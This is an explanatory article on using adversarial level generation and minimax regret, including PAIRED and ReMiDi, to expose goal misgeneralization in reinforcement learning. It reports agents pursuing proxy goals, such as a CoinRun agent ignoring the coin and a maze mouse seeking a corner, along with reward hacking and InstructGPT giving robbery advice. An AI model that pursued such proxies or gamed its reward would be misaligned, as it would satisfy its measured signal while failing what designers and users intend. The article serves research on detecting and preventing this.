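# Adversarial environment generation for finding where proxy signals and intended outcomes come apart

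## Proxies, intended goals and the environments that separate them

Adversarial environment generation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Normally the designer chooses the training environments in advance. In these methods, a second process, the adversary, picks or builds them during training, favouring those the learner handles badly. Researchers first promoted the idea as a way to speed up learning and make skills more reliable in unfamiliar environments. It is also relevant to safety because a program can do well in training while pursuing something other than what its designer wanted, and nobody notices until circumstances change.

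*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies this problem with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse earns one point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. In those mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the top-left corner takes the same routes and earns the same points as one that has learned to go to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that learned to go to the corner walks past the cheese to the empty corner. It still navigates the maze well, which distinguishes this failure from a lack of navigation skill.

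### Levels, return and regret

The maze's free parameters are the positions of the walls, the cheese and the mouse's start. Fixing all of them gives one *level*, and the *level space* is the set of all levels that an adversary could choose from. Even a toy maze has a large level space. On the 13-by-13 grid that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, each placement of mouse and cheese leaves 167 cells that may or may not hold a wall, which gives 2^167 layouts, or about 2 × 10^50.

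A *policy* is the mouse's rule for choosing a move from what it observes. Its *return* in a level is the total reward it collects there, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. A mouse that takes the cheese on its d-th step gets a return of γ^(d−1), so the shortest path gives the highest return. The *true goal* is the reward function that expresses what the designer intends (here, reaching the cheese). A *proxy goal* is a different reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour in most training levels (here, reaching the corner).

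Return alone is a poor guide to whether the mouse has gone wrong, since some mazes are simply long. *Regret* corrects for this. It is the best return achievable in the level minus the return that the current policy gets there. Writing V(π, θ) for the return of policy π in level θ:

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the cheese lies 5 steps from the start, with the corner 10 steps away in another direction. Going straight to the cheese earns 0.9^4, about 0.656. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.656. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on step 21 earns 0.9^20, about 0.122, so its regret is 0.534. If the cheese is in the corner instead, 10 steps away, both mice earn 0.9^9, about 0.387. This is the highest possible return in that level, so their regret is zero even though the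 return is well below 0.656.

The standard way to train across many levels is *domain randomization*, which means drawing each training level at random from a fixed distribution and maximizing the average return. Rare failures barely lower this average. If the cheese is moved in one level in a thousand, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most a thousandth of a point on average, because no return in this maze exceeds 1. Real training never reaches a perfect score, so a loss that small can easily go uncorrected.

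### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

In the example so far, the reward is correct. The mouse earns points only for cheese, but it still learns the wrong goal. This is *goal misgeneralization*. A less careful designer, who has only ever seen cheese in the corner, might instead reward the mouse for reaching the corner. The mouse would learn to do that, and when the cheese moved, it would still earn full reward without getting the cheese. This is *reward hacking*, in which the learner scores highly on a flawed reward without achieving the intended outcome. In this case, the proxy is the reward itself.

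The two mice look identical to an observer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by how they score on their training reward. Bad behaviour scores well under a misspecified reward, whereas a misgeneralizing learner scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. This affects the search for levels that expose bad behaviour, because regret is calculated from the reward the designer supplied. In the level with cheese 5 steps away, the first mouse has a regret of 0.656 if it stays in the corner. The second has a regret of zero, so a search for high regret misses the level, and a misspecified reward therefore needs separate remedies.

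The split is older than the term "goal misgeneralization". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test worlds a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. It calls the problem one of robustness when the two functions are the same and one of specification when they differ. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell, loses one point per step, and has a box in its way. The hidden function also subtracts 5 points if the agent pushes the box against a wall and 10 if it pushes it into a corner, where the move can no longer be undone. Across the suite, two learning algorithms of the time optimized the visible reward quite well but scored badly on the hidden function. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm had any way to learn of the extra requirement.

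The two faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a case where a designer writes an imperfect reward and the learner then generalizes badly from it. There is no reason to expect the second error to cancel the first.

### Which levels tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn "the goals come apart here" into a definition. Fix a level, a true goal and a proxy goal. The level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the true goal:

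{proxy-optimal policies} ⊆ {truly optimal policies}

If every proxy-optimal policy in a level is also optimal for the true goal, training on that level can never discourage a learner that pursues the proxy perfectly. A level is *distinguishing* if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls short on the true goal. This definition deliberately treats the two goals differently, because what matters is whether training pushes against the proxy. A policy that serves the true goal but fails the proxy is no cause for concern.

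An ordinary training maze, with the cheese in the corner and a clear path to it, is non-distinguishing because every shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese.

Moving the cheese to another spot that the mouse can reach makes the level distinguishing. A proxy-optimal mouse takes a shortest route to the corner and can then do anything, since reaching the corner is rewarded only once. One such mouse stays there and never eats the cheese. Another might go back for it, but the definition requires only one proxy-optimal policy that does badly on the intended goal, which is why the class is called "possibly" proxy-distinguishing. A level in this class can therefore penalize proxy-seeking without necessarily penalizing the particular mouse in training.

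A maze where the cheese lies away from the corner but behind a closed wall is non-distinguishing. No policy can reach the cheese, so every policy earns zero and is trivially optimal for the true goal, including the policies that are optimal for the proxy. So a level where the cheese has been moved and the return is as low as possible can still fail to separate the proxy from the true goal.

Adding a threshold to the definition excludes levels where the goals differ but little reward is at stake. For a constant C ≥ 0, a level is *C-distinguishing* if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best true return. The level with cheese 5 steps away qualifies for any C below 0.656. If the cheese is 40 steps away, the best return is 0.9^39, or about 0.016, so a mouse that never eats it loses only that much. With C = 0.1, this level is neither non-distinguishing nor C-distinguishing.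 The two classes cover every level only when C = 0.

### Experiments that separated the goals

Langosco and colleagues produced the first clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, using CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent was good at the game. But when the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The wide variety of terrain and hazards in the training levels did not prevent this, because the coin's position never varied.

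Very little of the agent's remaining score seems to have come from pursuing the coin. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an invisible coin, the agent's rewards hardly changed. In another replication, reported in a paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better monster-dodging could explain that gap.

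In the original study's best-known result, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin and found that 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failure. Nobody tried less than 2% in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later summarized the result as preventing the failure, which may be too strong. A reader, adamShimi, took the plot in an earlier write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), to show a threefold drop. The 2% result also does not carry over to other games. In later maze experiments, small shares of levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal often did too little. The failure was also harder to remove in Langosco and colleagues' own maze. They trained an agent with the cheese in the top-right corner, then let the cheese vary within a growing region around that corner, and the agent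 kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent's failure was easy to see, but identifying the goal it had learned took further work. It might have learned to move right, or to reach the tall wall that ends each level. One part of the agent chose moves and another estimated future reward, and the estimates peaked at the wall whether or not a coin was there. To distinguish the two goals, the experimenters made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The part that chose moves had learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

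Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the learner is capable of the intended task in the new setting, does not do it, and behaves consistently with some other goal. This excludes learners that have simply lost the ability to do the task. One of their agents gathered apples in a small grid while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. During training episodes of 25 steps, there were nearly always monsters present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, which left it with fewer apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, but this difference had too little effect on its score for it to learn to ignore unneeded shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced some periods without monsters and learned to focus on apples during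 them.

Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could often follow an expert bot that did so. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot, even though it could observe the penalties it received, and did far worse than a random policy. A third case involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked what 6 was before answering.

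Sometimes the learner itself creates the situation that separates the proxy from the intended goal. In one environment, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly as they became scarcer. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster increased its reward. Once it became good, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

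Their last case shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong goal from a wrong reward in practice. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It may have learned "be informative" from harmless questions and applied it to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred that answer, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also concede that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the collection shows that goal misgeneralization happens but gives little idea of how often.

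### Searching without knowing the proxy

In each of these cases, an environment that separates the proxy from the intended goal is easy to build once someone has identified the proxy. The experimenters could move the coin, lengthen the episode or pose a sum with no unknowns because they had chosen the proxy themselves or had already watched the agent fail. A designer working before deployment has neither advantage. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data but acknowledge that someone must anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety. They give the hypothetical example of an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, and so learned to treat booking restaurants as the goal.

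So the separating levels have to come from a search, and the search needs a score that can be calculated without knowing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer doesn't know the proxy goal or which levels distinguish it from the intended goal, but can train in such a level after finding it, and that the reward there is correct. Regret is a natural candidate for the score because calculating it takes only the true reward and the learner's behaviour. The corner-seeking mouse's regret of 0.656 would stand out even if no one had suspected that it was seeking corners.

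## Why searching for high regret exposes a proxy, and what the proof assumes

A high-regret level gives a designer a place to look for a proxy. The claim that training on such levels keeps a learner from adopting a proxy is stronger, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of it for an idealized learner. They compare two training objectives. The usual one maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The other, *minimax regret*, minimizes the policy's worst regret across the level space. Since real training never reaches a perfect score, they assume it can end at any policy whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best.

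### How an average hides a proxy

Suppose a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, meaning that in each one, some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. The other training levels are non-distinguishing. After deployment, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises to β. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy has an average training return within ε of the best. After deployment, that policy pursues the proxy perfectly, and its true return falls more than βC short of the best possible.

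To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues build the policy. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that does badly on the true goal (the definition guarantees that there is one). In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. This costs nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because every proxy-optimal policy there is also optimal for the true goal. In the C-distinguishing levels it costs at most 1, which is the whole range of the return. So, compared with the best possible policy:

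average loss in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε

After deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is more than βC.

In a version of the mouse example where every maze is solvable and there is no discounting, reaching the cheese is always worth 1. The cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand (α = 0.001), and training can stop at any policy whose average is within 0.01 of the best possible (ε = 0.01). A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.999 in training. The best possible average is 1, so this mouse is above the 0.99 needed for training to stop. If the cheese is away from the corner in every maze after deployment, the same mouse scores 0.

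Theorem 1 shows only what the objective permits. A mouse that goes to the cheese passes the same test with a score of 1, and the proof does not establish which of the two policies a neural network would learn. The CoinRun agents that largely recovered once 2% of the coins had moved therefore do not contradict the theorem. Training may have got within 2% of the best score, or the network may have been likely to learn to go to the coin anyway.

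If the average loss over all training levels is at most ε, then the average loss over the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. In the example, this bound is 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is no constraint because the loss can't exceed 1. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 on those levels, the designer would have to train to within 0.0001 of the best average. Raising α to 0.1 would give the same guarantee, but the designer would need to know which levels to add. If α is zero, reducing ε doesn't help.

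### How a worst case rules it out

Theorem 2, the positive result, shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average true return is within ε of the best under every distribution over the level space.

The proof starts by working out what the lowest achievable worst-case regret is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy observes which level it is in. One policy can then follow the best course of action for each level separately, which gives it zero regret everywhere. So the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε. Write Λ for any distribution over levels, V(π, Λ) for the average return of policy π under it, and π* for the policy that is optimal in every level:

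V(π*, Λ) − V(π, Λ) = average over Λ of regret(π, θ) ≤ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ≤ 0 + ε

In the example, the corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret of 1, a hundred times the tolerance of 0.01. The cheese has moved in only one maze in a thousand, but an adversary that maximizes regret can fill all of training with such mazes. Any mouse that meets the tolerance averages at least 0.99 after deployment, whether the cheese has moved in one maze in a thousand or in all of them.

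The theorem's formal statement includes a proxy goal to match Theorem 1, but the proof doesn't use that goal, α, β or C. The bound therefore holds at once for the corner, for any other landmark near the cheese in training, and for proxies nobody has thought of. A policy that pursues any of these at the expense of the cheese must lose return in some level, and minimax regret caps that loss at ε. This makes the result useful to a designer who doesn't know what to look for.

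The cap applies to lost return, though, and some levels offer little return. With discounting, cheese 40 steps away was worth only about 0.016, so at a tolerance of 0.02 a mouse could ignore the cheese in every maze that long and still count as near-optimal. The theorem also doesn't determine what goal, if any, the policy represents internally. A mouse could have some attraction to the corner, provided this never reduces its return by more than ε in any level.

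If training were perfect and every level had some chance of appearing, maximizing the average would give a policy that is optimal in every level, as minimax regret would. When training is imperfect, the two objectives differ only in where they allow the remaining error. Averaging allows all of it to fall in a few rare levels, and those are the levels where a proxy and the true goal diverge.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of optimal under every distribution over the level space, it is within ε of minimax regret. Those distributions include every one that puts all its weight on a single level, so the policy's regret can't exceed ε in any level. Other training methods may well produce such a policy, but any method that does has also solved the minimax regret problem to within ε. The converse matters less to a designer who expects only a few kinds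 of change after deployment, since a policy can be robust to those without being robust to everything.

The argument so far assumes a perfect adversary. Suppose instead that training ends with the policy's regret on the adversary's current levels within ε of the lowest possible, and within δ of the highest that any levels could produce against this policy. The policy's worst-case regret is then at most ε + δ, and so is its shortfall under any distribution of levels. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the mouse loses at most 0.06 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar bound, ε + η, for an adversary that responds to every possible policy with levels whose regret is within η of the highest.

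The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the adversary gets worse, but it can fail completely. For example, an adversary might only be able to choose among levels it has already come across. If it has never come across one with moved cheese, it finds a regret of 0 against the corner-seeking mouse when the true maximum is 1, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless. The designer can't measure δ from the training run, because that would require knowing the regret in levels the adversary failed to find.

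### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

Minimax regret is much older than deep reinforcement learning. Decision theorists study *choice under ignorance*, where someone must pick an option without knowing the state of the world or how probable each state is. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) analyzes rules for such choices axiomatically. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches three decision rules to methods of generating levels, with policies as the options and levels as the states.

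Laplace's rule weights every state equally and picks the option with the highest average return. Its counterpart is domain randomization with a uniform distribution. Wald's rule picks the option with the best worst-case return, and its counterpart is an adversary that minimizes the learner's return. Savage's rule is minimax regret. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, approximates it by comparing the learner's return with a second agent's.

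The paper also proves a more general result: for deterministic policies in a finite environment, almost any sensible ranking of policies matches a ranking by average return under some scheme for choosing levels in response to the policy. The main condition is that a policy whose worst result beats another's best never ranks below it. A designer who chooses how to generate levels is therefore also choosing a decision rule, perhaps without realizing it.

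Three mazes are enough to show how the rules differ. In the first, the cheese is in the corner. In the second, it is somewhere else the mouse can reach. In the third, it is away from the corner and completely walled off. The mouse can reach the corner in all three mazes, and the example again leaves out discounting.

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese moved | Cheese walled off | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
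|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Equal weights pick the right policy here by a wide margin, but the margin depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the designer describes the first maze as 998 slightly different mazes, the averages for going to the cheese and going to the corner become 0.999 and 0.998. Going to the cheese still has the higher average, but by so little that a small training error could hide the difference. With other rewards, the division can even change which option has the higher average. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) raises this objection to Laplace's rule in general, with an example in which option A yields 8 in one state and 2 in another, while option B yields 1 and 7. With equal weights, A averages 5 and B averages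 4. If the second state is counted as two identical states, A averages 4 and B averages 5, so the rule now picks B even though nothing about the world has changed.

Maze generators have the same problem. If a program places the cheese by picking one of the 169 cells at random, the cheese lands in the corner about 0.6% of the time. If it first chooses between "corner" and "elsewhere" with equal probability, that figure is 50%. Either method could seem neutral. Duplicating a level, however, doesn't change the worst return or the worst regret.

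Equal weights can also lead to failure when a safe option is available. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, in which a score of 75 or more counts as success. A steady policy scores 75 in every level. Each of five risky policies scores 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Equal weights favour the risky policies, which average 80. Changing the weights doesn't help, because at least one risky policy averages 80 or more under any fixed distribution over the levels. Minimax regret favours the steady policy because its regret is 25 in every level, while each risky policy has a regret of 100 in the level where it fails.

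They turn this into a theorem. If every score is clearly a success or a failure, the gap between the two is larger than the spread within either, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret picks such a policy. The result covers only policies that don't randomize. In the same example, a policy that picks one of the five risky policies at random before each level averages 80 in every level. Its regret is 20, lower than the steady policy's 25, but it fails a fifth of the time.

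### Why the lowest return is the wrong thing to look for

Wald's rule can fail to expose a proxy when some mazes are unsolvable. An adversary that looks for low returns can choose a maze where the cheese has moved and a corner-seeking mouse scores 0, but it can also choose one where the cheese is walled off and every mouse scores 0. In the table above, all three policies have a worst return of 0, so Wald's rule ranks the cheese-seeking mouse no higher than one that stands still. The rule can even prefer doing nothing. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 in both of two levels and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Wald's rule picks the policy that always scores 0, to avoid losing one point in a level where no policy can succeed.

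Theorem 4 generalizes this point. Let m be the best return that any policy can get in the least rewarding levels of the space. No policy can have a worst-case return above m, because the adversary can always pick those levels. A policy is therefore optimal under Wald's rule even if it gets m in those levels and, in every other level, only the smallest achievable return that is at least m. The objective doesn't reward it for doing better, even where a much higher return is possible. If the level space includes an unsolvable maze, m is 0 and every policy is optimal under this rule, including one that seeks the corner.

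Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed three methods that store high-regret levels for training so that they stored low-return levels instead. The stores quickly filled with mazes where the mouse earned nothing. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, with no path from the mouse to the cheese. Only about 18% of the mazes from their ordinary generator, which puts the cheese in the corner, were unsolvable. The figure was about 7% when the cheese could be placed anywhere, since walls can close off a corner more easily. As mazes with moved cheese came to dominate the training mixture, the share of unsolvable mazes in the store fell, but only to around half.

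The mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the mice failed to learn because they hardly ever received a reward. This is a cruder failure than the one in Theorem 4, where a capable policy has no reason to improve. The experiment therefore shows that minimizing return is a poor way to train in a space with many unsolvable levels, but it is weaker evidence about spaces where every level is solvable. If the best possible return were the same in every level, minimizing return and maximizing regret would select the same levels.

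Savage's rule has its own oddity, since adding an option can change the choice between two others. Take options A (8 or 2) and B (1 or 7) again. The worst regret is 5 for A and 7 for B, so A wins. Now add an option C that pays 0 in the first state and 12 in the second. A's worst regret rises to 10, because it pays 10 less than C in the second state. B's stays at 7 and C's is 8, so B wins. This can't happen when one policy is best in every level, as in the proof of Theorem 2, because that policy has zero regret and beats everything else. It can happen when the learner has to trade one level off against another.

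### When the policy cannot see which level it is in

Such trade-offs are unavoidable when two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the agent can't see which. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess, which gives an average reward of 0. A policy that always went to the correct arm would receive 1, so the agent has a regret of 1 that training can't reduce, called *irreducible regret*.

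Now suppose the adversary can choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9. Regret in an ordinary maze is then at most 0.9, even for an agent that learns nothing about it. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore end up offering each of the two T-mazes half the time, and the agent will see ordinary mazes rarely or never. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. The agent has achieved minimax regret, since its worst-case regret can't go below 1, but it may fail in ordinary mazes that it could have learned to solve.

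A minimax regret policy can therefore still follow a proxy. Suppose the ordinary mazes contain cheese. A mouse that guesses in the T-mazes and otherwise goes to the top-left corner has a worst-case regret of 1, the lowest achievable. It is an exact minimax regret policy even though it never goes after cheese that has moved from that corner, and the adversary has no incentive to show it a maze where the cheese has moved.

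Abdel Sadek and colleagues define an irreducible regret gap g as the lowest achievable worst-case regret over the whole level space, minus the lowest achievable regret on the deployment distribution. By Theorem 3, a policy within ε of minimax regret is within ε + g of the best available policy on that distribution. In the example, the lowest worst-case regret is 1, because of the T-mazes. A single policy can do perfectly in the cheese mazes, so the lowest regret there is 0 and g is 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in the cheese mazes, since it allows a loss of 1 where the most a policy can earn is 0.9.

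When the policy observes the whole level, both terms are zero and Theorem 3 reduces to Theorem 2. This is the case in the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, where the mouse's input includes every wall and the position of the cheese. The proof of Theorem 3 works for any restriction on the available policies, whether it comes from limited observation or from a network too small to hold a good policy for every level.

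As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose refining the policy further after it achieves minimax regret. They first solve the ordinary problem and note which levels the adversary uses. Then they freeze the policy's behaviour in every history of observations and actions that can arise in those levels. The adversary must now choose from the remaining levels, and the policy can change its behaviour only in histories that aren't frozen. They solve this smaller game for minimax regret and repeat the process until the adversaries have used every level. The result is a *Bayesian level-perfect* minimax regret policy.

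This procedure has three proven properties. The policy's worst-case regret over the whole space stays at the minimum. Its regret in levels that an earlier adversary used never changes. In each round, the worst regret over the levels not yet used falls or stays the same. The final policy also acts consistently with a Perfect Bayesian policy. In game theory, such a policy makes the optimal choice at every point, given some beliefs about which situation the player is in.

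In the mouse's case, the first round would freeze its behaviour in the T-mazes. The adversary could no longer use those, so it would move on to the mazes with moved cheese. If these look different from the T-mazes from the start, the mouse could still change everything it does there in the second round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement along these lines to deal with the gap in Theorem 3. It can't fix every case, because the frozen behaviour would carry over to any cheese maze that begins exactly like a T-maze, even if a different opening move would have been much better there.

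Beukman and colleagues built a version of the procedure called ReMiDi and compared it with a standard regret-based method that stores and replays levels. In one game, the agent has to pull the correct lever out of 64, earning 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The adversary can hide the answer, which changes the rewards to 10 and −10. A random guess then averages about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is never more than 2. As expected, the standard method trained almost entirely on hidden answers. Both methods' agents found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the best rate possible by guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent was right every time, while the standard method's agent still did about as well as random guessing.

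The same pattern appeared with simulated robots learning to walk. The adversary could disturb the robot's movements or set an unrelated task in which the robot had to perform an action it couldn't observe, with a large reward or penalty. The standard method concentrated on the unrelated task. In tests of undisturbed walking, its ant-shaped robot scored −50 to ReMiDi's 257, and its two-legged walker scored 126 to ReMiDi's 344. The effect was weaker in mazes where the adversary could blindfold the agent. The standard method trained almost exclusively on blindfolded levels, but its agent still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.

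All of these settings were built to contain a lot of irreducible regret. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because in some of them one policy can do well in every level. Existing methods also estimate regret imprecisely, which makes stagnation less likely. These experiments gave the adversary exact values, and an adversary with better estimates would be more likely to get stuck on levels where nothing can be learned. ReMiDi also has to know which histories can occur in a given set of levels. The experimenters could compute this exactly in their small environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

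### What the guarantee needs

Even for a policy that observes everything, Theorem 2 depends on the level space containing levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, because "every distribution" means every distribution over that space. The designer doesn't need to know which levels these are, but the adversary must be able to generate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that simulators and learned models of environments now offer very wide spaces, but a wide space doesn't help if it lacks the feature that matters. An assistant that learned to schedule social events in a simulator without pandemics would have no regret for booking restaurants, however the adversary arranged the diaries. If no separating level is available before deployment, the designer needs a different approach, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

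*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes a similar assumption in supervised learning. It studies minimax regret for a model that will face a different mix of examples from the one it trained on, and it assumes the new mix is a reweighting of the training distribution. A reweighting can make a rare case common, but it can't introduce a case that had no chance of appearing in training.

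The reward must also be correct in the separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that designers may get the reward wrong in exactly these unusual cases. The theorem would still hold for the reward as written, so it would guarantee a policy close to optimal for the wrong goal in every level of the space.

Finally, training has to get close to minimax regret. The theorem assumes a policy that is already within ε of it and doesn't show how to find one. When the level space and the set of policies are finite, the game between learner and adversary always has an equilibrium, but Beukman and colleagues stress that training isn't guaranteed to converge to it, which they consider a limitation of the whole field. Most methods run for a fixed number of steps. They also have to estimate regret, since the best achievable return in a level is usually unknown, and an adversary that follows a bad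 estimate can miss the levels where regret is high. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-based methods sometimes failed to reach minimax regret, and the resulting agents pursued the proxy.

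## PAIRED: an adversary that builds levels and is scored by a second agent

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) in 2020. It estimates regret by training a second agent. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants to train. The *antagonist* plays the same levels, and its score is an estimate of what was achievable. A third neural network, the adversary, builds the levels.

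### One round of training

In the original experiments, the adversary builds mazes on a grid with 169 free cells. It places the agent's starting point, then the goal, and then places walls for 50 turns. A wall placed on an occupied cell has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. At each turn the adversary observes the whole maze so far, the number of turns taken, and a list of random numbers that lets it build a different maze each time.

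The protagonist and the antagonist then each play the finished maze several times. They see only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction they are facing, so they have to explore. An agent that reaches the goal on step M, out of a limit of T steps, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. An agent that never reaches it earns 0. From these scores PAIRED calculates:

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

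Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best attempt made the estimate less noisy and rewarded the adversary more accurately for building mazes that are hard but solvable. One good run is evidence of what an agent can achieve, but it may be luck if the agent has to guess its way through the maze.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts all three networks. The adversary's reward is the estimated regret. In the published algorithm, the antagonist's reward is also the estimated regret, and the protagonist's is its negative. Neither agent can change the other's score in a given maze, so these rewards favour much the same behaviour as the ordinary maze reward, but the other agent's luck adds noise. Dennis and colleagues tried both and found that agents trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve more complex mazes, but their main transfer tests used agents trained on regret. *JaxUED*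 (2024), a software library, trains both agents on the ordinary reward and uses regret only for the adversary.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the scoring works. They are based on a limit of 250 steps, four attempts per agent and no discounting.

| Round | Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
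| 2 | Goal behind one wall | 0.91 (reached on step 25) | 0.205 (one success, on step 50) | 0.705 |
| 3 | Long, winding route | 0.28 (reached on step 200) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Much later | Goal behind one wall | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Both agents score 0 on the unsolvable maze in round 1, so the difference is 0 and the adversary gets no reward. An adversary that looks for low returns would be rewarded for the same maze.

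The adversary's reward is more than twice as high in round 2 as in round 3, although the round 2 maze is easier. The antagonist gets a higher reward for solving a maze quickly, so the adversary scores highest with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist has learned to get around one wall, that maze gives the adversary a reward of only 0.01, and the winding one gives it more. Difficulty can therefore rise with the protagonist's ability without anyone setting a schedule.

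The same scoring could reveal that the protagonist has learned a proxy. Suppose the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner, the antagonist reaches it on step 25, and the protagonist goes to the corner and stays there. The estimated regret is then 0.91. This works only if the antagonist isn't seeking the corner too.

### What holds at equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has minimax regret at such an equilibrium if the adversary and the antagonist also can't gain by changing their strategies together. The two can then be treated as a single player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss, so the result follows from the minimax theorem for two-player games.

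Without the extra condition, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The protagonist could always bring the estimated regret down to zero by copying the antagonist, so the estimated regret is at most zero at equilibrium. The adversary chooses the level where the estimated regret is highest, so it can't be above zero in any other level either.

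Under this weaker guarantee, the protagonist can still follow a proxy. Suppose both mice always go to the corner and the adversary always puts the cheese there. Neither mouse can do better in those mazes, and the adversary can't gain by moving the cheese, because both mice would miss it and the estimate would stay at zero. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist does as well as the antagonist in every maze, even though both ignore cheese outside the corner. The stronger condition excludes this case, because the adversary and antagonist would both gain if the adversary moved the cheese while the antagonist learned to follow it. In practice, training adjusts each network separately and in small steps, so it may never find that joint change.

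The paper's theorem about tasks with clear success and failure has a short proof. Let C be the gap between the lowest score for a success and the highest score for a failure. The theorem requires scores to vary by less than C among successes and among failures, so a policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret below C in every level. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret of at least C there, so it can't have the lowest worst-case regret.

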